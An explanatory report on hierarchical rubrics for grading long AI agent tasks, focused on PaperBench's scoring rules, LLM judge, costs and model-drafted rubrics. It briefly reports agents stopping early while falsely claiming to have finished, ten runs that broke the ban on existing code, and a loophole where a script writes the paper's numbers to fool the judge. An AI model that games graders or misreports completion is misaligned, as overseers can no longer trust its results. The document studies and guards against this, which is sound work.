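# Grading Long Agent Tasks with Hierarchical Rubrics, and the Risk of Favouring Expected Solutions

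## What a hierarchical rubric is and what it is used to grade

A hierarchical rubric is a list of grading criteria arranged as a tree. The top of the tree is a broad requirement, such as a sound demand forecast for a warehouse. The rubric's writer divides it into smaller requirements and keeps dividing those until a grader can settle each one with a yes or a no. The grader judges only the requirements at the bottom, and the overall score is calculated from those answers.

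Researchers use such rubrics mainly to grade AI agents, which are systems built on a large language model that run programs, browse the web and edit files over many steps. Agents now attempt long-horizon tasks, which take a skilled person hours to weeks and end in a large piece of work such as a document or code repository. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses hierarchical rubrics to grade agents' attempts to replicate machine-learning papers. Rubric grading in general has since grown. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the legal AI company Harvey released a benchmark in May 2026 with more than 1,200 long legal tasks and over 75,000 expert-written criteria, or about sixty per task.

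### Why exact answers and unit tests fall short

The easiest way to grade work is to compare it with a stored answer. This works when a task has one right answer that can be written in only one way, but even some exam questions don't meet that condition. *ARB* (Sawada, Paleka and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of advanced problems in mathematics, physics and other subjects. The researchers could accept numerical answers within 1% of the right value. Algebraic answers were harder to grade because one expression has many equivalent forms, and the software they used to test equivalence made errors and could not handle set notation. They had to read the proofs themselves.

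Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by asking only questions with short, fixed answers. Researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon argue in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) that this makes a benchmark less representative of what people really ask for. For example, a request to find five pieces of furniture on IKEA's website within a budget has many right answers, which change with the catalogue.

The usual automatic check for code is a unit test, a small program that calls one part of the code with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. The test's author has to know in advance what that part is called and what input it accepts. An agent that builds a repository from scratch chooses its own files and function names, so a test written beforehand has no known function to call. A unit test also cannot check whether the advice in a report follows from its figures. Starace and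 colleagues write that the output of their tasks "cannot be programmatically graded". Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web-browsing tasks, that the hand-written checks used in earlier web benchmarks are too hard to write for tasks that span many live sites.

That leaves judgement by a person or a model. The simplest form is a single pass or fail for the whole run, which Jang and colleagues compared with a rubric. Human annotators marked 120 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and model judges were scored on how well they agreed with the annotators. The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A model giving one verdict on the whole run scored 0.51, while a model checking the criteria one at a time scored 0.79 on the individual criteria and 0.85 on whether a run had met all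 of them. The gap is large, but the annotators had also worked criterion by criterion, which favours a judge that works from the same list.

### The parts of a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric by four properties. The criteria are in plain language, have explicit relations to one another, separate into independent units, and can be checked by different graders with the same result.

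A *criterion* is one requirement on the work. In a hierarchical rubric, a criterion at the bottom of the tree is a *leaf*, and only leaves are graded directly. Each criterion has a *weight*, a number giving its importance relative to its siblings, the other criteria under the same parent. A criterion with a weight of 2 is twice as important as a sibling with a weight of 1, but weights under different parents can't be compared this way.

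The grader gives each leaf a *binary verdict*, 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, also supports ordered levels and unordered categories. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a model scoring work from 1 to 5 may give nearly everything a 3, a known weakness of numerical ratings. PaperBench and Mind2Web 2 both use only binary leaves.

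An *LLM judge* is a large language model that decides whether a piece of work meets a criterion. It receives the criterion and the work, or the relevant parts of it, and returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends each criterion in a separate request so that a good impression on one point does not affect the verdict on the next. The judge may also receive a *reference solution*, a worked answer that the judge or the rubric's author treats as correct. Some authors derive the criteria from a reference solution.

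A *method criterion* concerns how the agent did the work, such as which statistical model it fitted, while an *outcome criterion* concerns what the work achieved, such as how accurate the forecast was. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish rubrics for a model's intermediate steps from rubrics for its final output. They give the main reason for checking the steps, which is that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. This distinction differs slightly from the first, because a grader can often check a method criterion in the final output by reading the submitted code.

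### How the tree becomes a score

The basic rule, which Starace and colleagues use, is that a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For children with scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The calculation works up from the leaves to the root, whose score is the grade. Each criterion's share is its weight divided by the total weight of its sibling group, including itself. The most a leaf can contribute to the grade is the product of the shares of all the criteria on the path from the root to that leaf.

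In an invented example, an agent must forecast next year's demand at a warehouse and write a report for its manager. The rubric's author expects a seasonal ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its past values and past forecasting errors, here with a pattern that repeats each year. The model's "order" is the number of past terms it includes. An information criterion is a formula used to choose the order; it rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. The table shows the whole rubric, with verdicts for a submission that uses ARIMA and does everything right except that its error is 12% on the held-out year, a year of data kept back for testing.

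| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Kind | Share of total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, data (1) | Sales history cleaned (1) | method | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 1 |
| A, data (1) | Holidays marked (1) | method | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 1 |
| B, forecast (2) | Seasonal ARIMA model fitted (1) | method | 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 1 |
| B, forecast (2) | Order chosen by an information criterion (1) | method | 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.125 | 1 |
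| B, forecast (2) | Error on the held-out year under 10% (2) | outcome | 2/4 × 2/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| C, report (1) | Range of likely demand stated (1) | outcome | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 1 |
| C, report (1) | Stocking advice follows from the forecast (1) | outcome | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 1 |

Branches A and C score 1. Branch B scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, because the failed leaf carries half the weight in the branch. The total is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75.

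Adding up the shares of the six leaves that the submission meets also gives 0.75, and the two methods agree for any tree under the averaging rule. A weighted tree therefore gives the same score as a flat list whose weights are the leaf shares, but the tree makes those weights easier to set. The author compares only siblings, and multiplying the weights along the path to each leaf gives its share, so nobody has to decide directly whether marking holidays matters more than stating a range.

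The tree also prevents a branch from gaining weight just because the rubric's author describes it in more detail. Suppose the author replaces "sales history cleaned" with four leaves of weight 1, for duplicates, gaps, returns and units. Data handling still counts for a quarter of the total. In a flat list with the same leaf weights, its share would grow from 2 points out of 8 to 5 out of 11, although it matters no more than before. Within the branch, however, the holidays leaf would shrink from 0.125 to 0.05 of the total, unless the author put the four new leaves under their own parent.

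The leaves can stand in for the whole task only if each criterion is divided completely into its children. Starace and colleagues wrote their trees so that work which satisfies all the children of a criterion also satisfies the criterion. The averaging rule also depends on the converse, that work which satisfies a criterion satisfies all its children. Work therefore loses marks for every unmet child, even if it satisfies the parent in a way the rubric's author did not foresee.

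### Other ways of adding up

Many rubrics are flat lists rather than trees. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight available. Rao and Callison-Burch describe one such benchmark, ResearcherBench, with 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria weighted from 1 to 3. Their own software also accepts negative weights as penalties. It subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the positive points available, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. As a flat list with the leaf weights in the table, the warehouse rubric has 8 points, and the ARIMA submission earns 6 of them, for a score of 0.75. If the author added a penalty of 1 for any invented figure in the report, and the report contained one, the score would fall to 5/8, or 0.625.

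Another choice is whether to give partial credit. For Odysseys, whose tasks carry flat lists of 3 to 12 criteria, Jang and colleagues report both the mean share of criteria met and the share of tasks in which the agent met every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, scored 68.9% on the first measure and 44.5% on the second. If its failures had fallen at random, with six criteria to a task, it would have completed only about 11% of tasks (0.689⁶). So the model completes many tasks in full and does badly on others, and the mean alone would not show this.

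The gap between models can also be quite different on the two figures. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by 49.8% to 38.4% on the mean, but by 31.0% to 10.5% on completed tasks. The completion rate matters more to someone who needs the finished job, but the mean is needed to track weak models. The weakest model in the study completed 1% of tasks, so the completion rate would show little of its progress.

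The all-criteria-met score gets harsher as the list gets longer, and it magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails one leaf in a hundred, independently each time. With 34 leaves, almost three in ten flawless submissions would miss a perfect score. Under averaging, the same mistakes would lower a flawless submission's score by about one point in a hundred.

*Mind2Web 2* takes a middle course. Its 130 web-search tasks have rubric trees with 34 leaves on average and 357 at most, up to six layers deep. The designers mark some nodes as *critical*, meaning that a failure there fails the parent at once. The rule has three cases:

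- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- If all critical children score 1 and there are also non-critical children, the parent's score is the plain average of the non-critical ones.
- If all the children are critical and all score 1, the parent scores 1.

Some nodes are also *sequential*, which means that if an early check fails, the judge skips the checks that depend on it. For example, if the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, and the agent finds the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the address. The benchmark reports the average root score as Partial Completion and the share of perfect scores as Success Rate. These are much the same two measures that Odysseys uses.

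Gates of this kind suit requirements that must be met for the rest of the work to have any value, such as a shopper's spending limit. They need care because a critical child earns no credit of its own. If the warehouse rubric's author made the error leaf critical and kept the other weights, a submission with 12% error would get nothing for branch B. One with 8% error would pass the gate, but its score for the branch would depend entirely on the two ARIMA leaves, whose shares of the total would double to 0.25 each. An author who made this change to stress accuracy would have increased the penalty for departing from the expected method.

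The rules can put the same set of verdicts almost anywhere on the scale. For the ARIMA submission with 12% error they give:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Flat list, all seven criteria equal | 0.86 |
| Tree with weighted averages | 0.75 |
| Tree with the error leaf critical, other weights unchanged | 0.50 |
| Tree with the error leaf and branch B both critical | 0 |
| All criteria met, or nothing | 0 |

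### Where rubrics came from

Rubrics come from education. Teachers grade essays either holistically, with one mark for the overall impression, or analytically, with a separate mark for each criterion. Holistic grading is quicker, but analytic grading shows students where they went wrong. An educational rubric normally describes several levels of quality for each criterion, while a list of yes-or-no items is usually called a checklist. Chen and colleagues treat such lists as a third type of rubric, the atomic rubric. AI researchers have settled on the word "rubric" for a tree with binary leaves, though it is closer to a nested checklist than to what most teachers mean by the word.

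Sawada and colleagues applied the method to mathematics and physics problems that had been hard to mark automatically. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a reference solution and a few handwritten example rubrics, and had it write a 10-point rubric that assigned points to the intermediate steps. GPT-4 then graded each answer step by step, giving partial credit. Its scores for its own answers correlated well with those of human graders (0.91 on symbolic physics problems, 0.78 on symbolic mathematics and 0.82 on proofs), but it gave proofs 3.8 points on average, while the humans gave 2.65. The researchers did not think the method reliable enough to replace human grading. They also noted the "obvious limitation" that a rubric may not cover a correct solution, though GPT-4 seldom produced such solutions.

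A year later, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) applied the method to professional documents. It argues that drafting, advising and assessing risk are too complicated for multiple-choice marking. The company's lawyers wrote a separate rubric for each task, with positive points weighted by importance and negative points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. A typical criterion is that the answer must give the termination fee as $10,000,000. The score is the net points divided by the positive points available, and Harvey interprets it as the percentage of a lawyer-quality piece of work that the model has completed. That interpretation is generous, because a contract with 74% of the points might need an hour's correction or redrafting from scratch, depending on which points are missing.

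Starace and colleagues cite both projects as earlier uses of rubrics to turn a vague, complex task into simpler, better-specified ones. They add that many other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid as theirs.

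## How PaperBench grades a replication attempt

PaperBench asks an agent to repeat the experiments in a machine-learning paper, writing all the code itself. Its twenty papers were Spotlight or Oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues estimate that replicating one takes a human expert at least several days.

PaperBench's selection process favours papers that a rubric can describe. A language model first removed papers that lacked a substantial experiment, were too vague to replicate from the text, or needed several linked machines, human annotators or a closed model such as GPT-4. Starace and colleagues then read a random sample of the rest and approached 42 authors before 20 agreed to help write the rubrics.

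### The task and its rules

One of the twenty papers is about predicting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after its developers retrain it to fix an error. An agent trying to replicate this paper receives the text, instructions and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities and mark some parts as out of scope. It does not receive the rubric, because Starace and colleagues did not want agents to tailor their work to the criteria.

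The agent must infer from the paper what the rubric rewards, with some help from the instructions. It earns partial credit, weighted by each part's importance to the paper's main contributions. Its results need only follow the general trends of the original, within a reasonable margin. Experiments that appear only in the appendix don't count, but if a main experiment depends on a detail in the appendix, the agent must get that detail right.

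In OpenAI's tests, each agent had up to 12 hours on a Linux machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. It could run commands, write Python, browse the web and spend up to $1,000 on OpenAI's models. The benchmark itself does not limit time or computing power, but OpenAI asks researchers to report what they used.

The main prohibition is on using existing code, because PaperBench is meant to test whether an agent can build the experiments itself. Each paper has a blacklist of websites, including the authors' own repository and any other online replication. A program searches the agent's logs for blacklisted addresses, and a person reviews the matches. Starace and colleagues found ten violations in 646 runs and set those scores to 0.

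### Running the code on a fresh machine

The agent must submit a code repository with a top-level script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs every experiment and writes out the results. When the attempt ends, the benchmark's software copies the repository to a fresh machine with the same kind of GPU and runs the script there. The judge then grades the repository along with the result files and log, `reproduce.log`, from that run.

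This step requires the numbers to come from the new run, so an agent gets no credit for a table of results it left in the repository. Starace and colleagues allowed each script 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few of them ran the papers' experiments at full size.

### The three types of leaf

Every leaf in a PaperBench rubric has one of three types. The instructions to the agent illustrate them with a toy paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's:

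- A *Code Development* leaf asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. In the toy case, the repository must contain a program that counts the r's.
- An *Execution* leaf asks whether something happened when `reproduce.sh` ran. Here the script must have run the counting program.
- A *Result Match* leaf asks whether the output of the run agrees with a finding in the paper. Here the output file must give the number 3.

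Real leaves are more specific. For the forecasting paper, one Code Development leaf requires code that runs a particular language model on a particular test set and scores its answers by exact match. An Execution leaf requires the script to have evaluated one version of the forecasting method on every combination of model and dataset in one of the paper's tables. A Result Match leaf requires the recorded scores to show that removing one component makes the forecasts worse in every setting.

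The judge sees different files for each type:

| Files | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| `reproduce.sh` | yes | yes | yes |
| `reproduce.log` | no | yes | yes |
| Output of the run | no | no | yes |

A submission without a `reproduce.sh` scores 0 on all Execution and Result Match leaves, however good its code.

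Starace and colleagues included Execution and Code Development leaves because results are hard to match. They accept that matching the results is replication by definition, so a rubric could consist only of Result Match leaves, but then an agent that wrote most of the code correctly could score 0, the same as one that wrote nothing. Execution leaves give credit for progress towards a result, and Code Development leaves for progress towards a successful run.

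PaperBench also considered the opposite simplification, grading only the code. This would work in principle, because fully correct code produces the right results, but in practice nobody can establish that a large program is correct just by reading it.

Giving partial credit greatly affects what the rubrics contain. Across all twenty papers, they have 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and 566 Result Match leaves. Only about 7% of the criteria concern the findings. The rest give credit for writing or running particular things, so they are mostly method criteria.

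### The size of the rubrics

Each tree starts from the statement that the agent has reproduced the paper. In the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper, one path runs from that statement through the implementation of the necessary methods, the model's architecture, and one network within it, to a leaf on how that network rounds a reward into 32 bins. Starace and colleagues kept dividing requirements until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. They weighted each requirement by its importance to the paper, not its difficulty.

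Later children of a node depend on earlier ones, so a leaf about a result comes after the leaves about the method that produces it. However, the rubric does not record which earlier requirements a leaf depends on, and the score does not use the order. PaperBench has no equivalent of Mind2Web 2's critical and sequential nodes, so a failed leaf lowers the score only by its own share.

The rubric trees range from 69 leaves to 1,963. The largest is for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, and 1,815 of its leaves are Execution leaves. It contains 23.6% of the benchmark's 8,316 leaves, so if the benchmark's score were the share of all leaves passed, almost a quarter of the score would depend on this one paper.

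The actual score is the plain average of the twenty papers' scores, so each paper counts for 5%. An agent that perfectly replicated only the largest paper would score 5%, not 23.6%, the same as if it had replicated only the smallest. The average leaf in the smallest rubric therefore counts about 28 times as much as the average leaf in the largest.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

Human grading takes tens of hours per attempt, so Starace and colleagues built an LLM judge called SimpleJudge. In the main experiments it ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. It grades one leaf at a time:

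1. The software collects the files that could bear on the leaf. For Code Development and Execution leaves these are source code, configuration files and documentation. For Result Match leaves they are documentation and text files likely to contain tables, provided that the files changed after `reproduce.sh` started.
2. If all of these fit into the amount of text that the judge model can take in at once, the judge receives them all. Otherwise it first sees a list of file names, along with the paper and the criterion, and ranks the files by relevance. It then receives the top ten, or as many of them as fit.
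3. The judge receives the paper, the addendum, any extra notes written for the judge alone, the selected files and the criterion. It also sees the criteria above the leaf in the tree and the siblings that come before it, as context and not for grading.
4. The judge writes down what it expects a correct solution to look like, based on the paper, and what it will look for in the submission. It then compares the submission with these expectations and gives a score of 1 or 0, with its reasons.
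5. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from the written answer and records whether it is valid.

This account follows the appendix of the PaperBench paper and the prompts printed there. The main text differs on one point, stating that the judge receives the whole rubric. This matters because a judge that saw every criterion could use later ones, including the expected results, to interpret an earlier one.

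In the fourth step, the judge writes a brief reference solution for each leaf. This should help it notice when plausible-looking code does something other than what the paper describes. It also ties the verdict to an expected solution. The prompt calls the paper "the ground truth for what constitutes a correct implementation", and an agent that reaches the same result by another method has to convince a judge that has just written down the paper's method. The submission may also influence the judge's expectations, because its files come earlier in the prompt and the judge has read them before writing the reference solution.

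The judge may never see some correct work. According to its prompt, the judge has all the files from the submission and should count anything missing as a failure. For a large repository, though, it actually has at most ten files. If the function that satisfies a leaf is in any other file, the judge will probably fail that leaf wrongly. The judge chooses the ten files by name and location alone, so a repository with unusual file names or many small files is probably at greater risk. Results that an agent saves only as an image have a similar problem, since the files collected for Result Match leaves are text.

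The judge does not see the source code when it grades a Result Match leaf, so a script could skip the experiment and write the paper's numbers into a new file with the right date. Running the script on a fresh machine does not prevent this, although the Code Development and Execution leaves for the same experiment should still fail. Starace and colleagues write that they cannot yet rule out loopholes, and suggest testing judges with submissions designed to deceive them.

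### The first results

Starace and colleagues tested six models on all twenty papers, with three runs per paper. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now of historical interest, but they show which types of leaf the models earned their scores on. The table gives average scores in per cent, overall and for each type of leaf. "Kept working" marks a second version of the agent that could not end the task early.

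| Agent | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o1, kept working | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept working | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
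| o3-mini, kept working | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, kept working for 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three human attempts, three papers only | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The agents earned almost all of their credit for code that looked right to the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall but only 0.7% on Result Match leaves, and o1 scored 24.4% without matching a single result. By the strict definition of replication, the agents replicated almost nothing. The judge also agrees with experts less on code leaves than on any other type.

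The table also allows a rough estimate of the weights. Since o1 scored 24.4% overall, with 43.3% on code, 4.5% on execution and 0% on results, the Code Development leaves must have somewhat more than half of the total weight. On that estimate, an agent could score above 50% by writing all the code correctly and never running it.

With the first version of the agent, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped well before the time limit, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues therefore wrote a new *scaffold*, the program around the model that supplies its tools and instructions. It removed the option of ending the task and asked the model to take only the next step each time. o1's score almost doubled and Claude's fell, which put o1 ahead. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Because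 the scaffold can change scores this much, a PaperBench score applies to a model and scaffold together.

For the human comparison, PaperBench recruited eight people who held or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. They made three independent attempts to replicate each of four papers. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue, for up to four weeks of part-time work. One of these four attempts ended at 24 hours, which left three papers for the longer comparison. On those three, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

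The human figure is the best of three attempts, while the o1 figure averages repeated runs, so part of the gap comes from picking the best attempt. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The change over time is more informative than the gap. At first o1 was ahead, but it made little progress after the first hour and fell behind the humans after about a day. Even the best human attempts matched few of the papers' results, scoring 8.9% on Result Match leaves. That supports giving partial credit, because a rubric that graded only results would have put skilled people near the bottom of the scale too.

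### PaperBench Code-Dev

Starace and colleagues estimate that running o1 on the full benchmark costs about $400 per paper in model fees, or $8,000 for all twenty, before grading. They therefore released a lighter version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the agent only has to write the code. The benchmark's software skips the reproduction step, and the judge grades only the Code Development leaves. Agents no longer need a graphics processor, and grading costs about 85% less.

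In this version, o1 scored 43.4% with the scaffold that kept it working on the task. It scored almost the same on this type of leaf in the full benchmark, so dropping the other requirements did not noticeably improve its code.

Code-Dev is a weak substitute for the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. The correlation was measured only for o1, so it does not establish whether the two versions would rank different models in the same order. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication. Scores from the two versions should never appear in the same ranking, because the same model and scaffold scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

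### Scores since 2025

OpenAI continued to run PaperBench on its new models and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers ten of the twenty papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. The agent could not browse the web. OpenAI used the same subset for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. It compares the models with one another in the text of the cards but gives the percentages only in charts.

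| Model | Papers | Web access | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | yes | SimpleJudge with o3-mini | 21.0% |
| o1, kept working | 20 | yes | SimpleJudge with o3-mini | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 | no | not stated | above GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | no | not stated | one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 10 | no | not stated | above both of these |

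The later results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They cover ten papers that the cards do not list, and the choice of papers could affect the score a great deal. In its main run with the second scaffold, o1 would have scored 32.8% on its ten best papers and 16.1% on its ten worst. OpenAI chose the subset by data size rather than difficulty, so the true effect is probably much smaller than these extremes, but readers cannot calculate it from the cards.

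The missing judge matters for a similar reason. Starace and colleagues expected better judges to replace theirs over time, and a stricter or more lenient judge would change the scores even if the agents' work stayed the same.

Small differences between the newer models are also hard to interpret. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a lower reasoning effort than the two Codex models. The same agent's score on a paper can also vary widely by chance from one run to the next. o1's three passes over the twenty papers averaged 26.3%, 24.4% and 22.5%. If newer models vary as much, a gap of one percentage point on ten papers is no evidence that one model is better.

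A model might also reproduce code it learned in training, since the authors' code for nearly all the papers is on the public web. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned it, but warned that later models might have. Blocking web access during the test does not stop a model from using code it has memorised.

Incomplete reporting of this kind is common. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) began with an attempt to choose between two published scores, about ten points apart, for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. An afternoon spent reading the reports and the benchmark's code did not settle whether the scores were comparable. The audit then rated how fully benchmark papers describe the set-up behind their scores. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38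 out of 1, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. The sample is small and the scale is new, but the audit covers details that readers need in order to compare PaperBench scores, such as the scaffold, the stopping rule and the grader.

### Use in safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, such as the ability to do AI research without human help. Starace and colleagues write that PaperBench "can be used" to measure autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and research ability under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

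Chen and colleagues go further in their 2026 survey. They refer to the adoption of PaperBench into all three frameworks and take this as a sign that rubric-based evaluation has become part of the infrastructure of AI governance, but they give no source for the adoption. Starace and colleagues cite versions of the frameworks from 2023 and 2024, before the benchmark existed, so those versions cannot have adopted it. Their original paper is evidence only that they proposed its adoption.

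OpenAI has used PaperBench in practice. All three system cards from late 2025 list it among several tests of "AI self-improvement", alongside tasks such as data-science competitions and changes to OpenAI's own code. OpenAI used the tests together to decide whether a model had reached the "High" level of its framework, which it defines as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer, and concluded each time that the model had not. The text of the cards sets no PaperBench score that would count as High, and the benchmark served as one piece of evidence for OpenAI's judgement rather than as a formal threshold.

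PaperBench may not have kept that role for long. In February 2026, the self-improvement section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex listed only two tests, and PaperBench was not one of them. In the first, the model tries to reproduce changes that OpenAI's staff made to a large internal code repository, and hidden unit tests grade the outcome. In the second, it tries to diagnose real problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The section does not explain the change.

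## What rubrics cost, and whether models can write them

Writing the rubrics took more time than any other part of building PaperBench. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper, and colleagues revised it over several rounds. One of that paper's original authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. Starace and colleagues report that each rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of work, spread over several weeks.

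A larger budget would probably not have helped much, because fewer than half of the authors the team approached agreed to take part, and the team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to its standard. A rubric writer has to understand the paper in depth, because a criterion with one wrong setting fails every agent that uses the right one.

The work of writing a rubric comes more from the number of criteria than from the difficulty of any one of them. PaperBench's rubrics have 416 leaves on average. If a rubric takes 40 hours, a low reading of "many tens", each leaf takes less than six minutes, including review. At that rate, the 75,000 criteria in Harvey's legal benchmark would take more than 7,000 hours. Legal criteria may be quicker or slower to write, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows why benchmark designers would like models to write some of the criteria.

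### What grading costs, and how reuse spreads the cost of writing

Grading is a separate expense. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human grader costs $1,200 per attempt, for 12 hours' work at an assumed $100 an hour. That may be too low, since grading took tens of hours in their early experiments. SimpleJudge graded an attempt for about $66 with o3-mini. With other models, the cost ranged from $8 for GPT-4o-mini to $830 for o1, about twice the $400 it cost to have o1 make an attempt.

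These are all early-2025 prices, and the amount of text involved is a better guide to the cost today. SimpleJudge reads about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt and writes about 2 million, which gives:

grading cost = 50 × (price per million tokens read) + 2 × (price per million tokens written)

At assumed prices of $2 and $10, the cost is $120. Most of that pays for reading, because the judge receives the paper and the selected files again for every leaf, roughly 120,000 tokens each time. Dividing one leaf into four therefore adds three readings of nearly the same material. Starace and colleagues expect more reliable judges to need less finely divided rubrics, which would be cheaper to write and to grade with. They have also experimented with a judge that marks whole branches at once.

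The cost of writing a rubric is spread over all the attempts graded with it. If a rubric costs W to write and is used to grade n attempts, and grading each attempt costs G, then the cost per attempt is W ÷ n + G. The table assumes that W is $4,000, or 40 hours at $100 an hour.

| Attempts per rubric | Writing cost per attempt | With o3-mini as judge ($66) | With a human grader ($1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
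| 1 | $4,000 | $4,066 | $5,200 |
| 10 | $400 | $466 | $1,600 |
| 32 | $125 | $191 | $1,325 |
| 60 | $67 | $133 | $1,267 |
| 600 | $7 | $73 | $1,207 |

The human column includes the cost of writing the rubric because PaperBench's human graders use it too. The row for 32 attempts is close to PaperBench's first use, since OpenAI's 646 runs come to about 32 per paper. At 60 attempts, writing the rubric costs about as much per attempt as the judge does. Adding $400 for the agent's run brings the total to about $533 per attempt, an eighth of which is the cost of writing the rubric.

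A detailed rubric is therefore affordable for a benchmark that many laboratories will run. It makes little sense for a company that wants to grade one report, because the company could pay an expert much less than $4,000 to read it. A developer who trains a model against a rubric may use it thousands of times, so almost all the money goes on grading, and an error in the rubric affects every grade.

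### Drafts by models, corrected by people

Some recent benchmarks use a language model to write the first draft of the rubric. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint files, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted both the rubric tree and the code that scores its leaves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics written by people, but these are for single answers and usually have only four to six criteria.

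| Project | First draft | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Two research engineers | Several rounds of internal review, then an author of the paper |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two annotators, working independently | A senior reviewer merges the two versions; further checks for contradictions and overlap |
| *Xpertbench* | A language model, from a reference answer | Experts refine it and at least one more expert reviews it; senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks |
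| *PPT-Eval* | Two language models | Six experts revise in two rounds; about 150 hours in all |

*PPT-Eval* reports that the drafts greatly sped up the work, though the rubrics still took about 150 hours of human effort. How much time a draft saves depends on whether reviewing is quicker than writing. But Starace and colleagues found model-written rubrics hard to review and improve when the rubrics were as complex as theirs. At an assumed three minutes per leaf, reading an average PaperBench rubric once would take about 21 hours, half the time assumed above for writing it.

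Reviewers reading a draft rubric can also find a wrong criterion more easily than a missing one. To notice that the rubric has left out an important experiment, they have to know the paper about as well as a rubric writer would. Drafting from a reference answer, as in *Xpertbench*, also carries that answer's choices into the draft, and the experts have to work out which were optional.

### Rubrics written by models alone

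In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found models such as o1 to be "excellent partners" for understanding and summarising papers. But the models struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after much work on the prompts. The team describes these experiments as preliminary and gives no figures for them.

In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first systematic test of model-written rubrics for paper reproduction. They converted rubrics into checklists and had two models generate rubrics in four settings. They compared each generated rubric with a reference rubric on the wording of the criteria and on the scores the two rubrics produced for the same code repositories.

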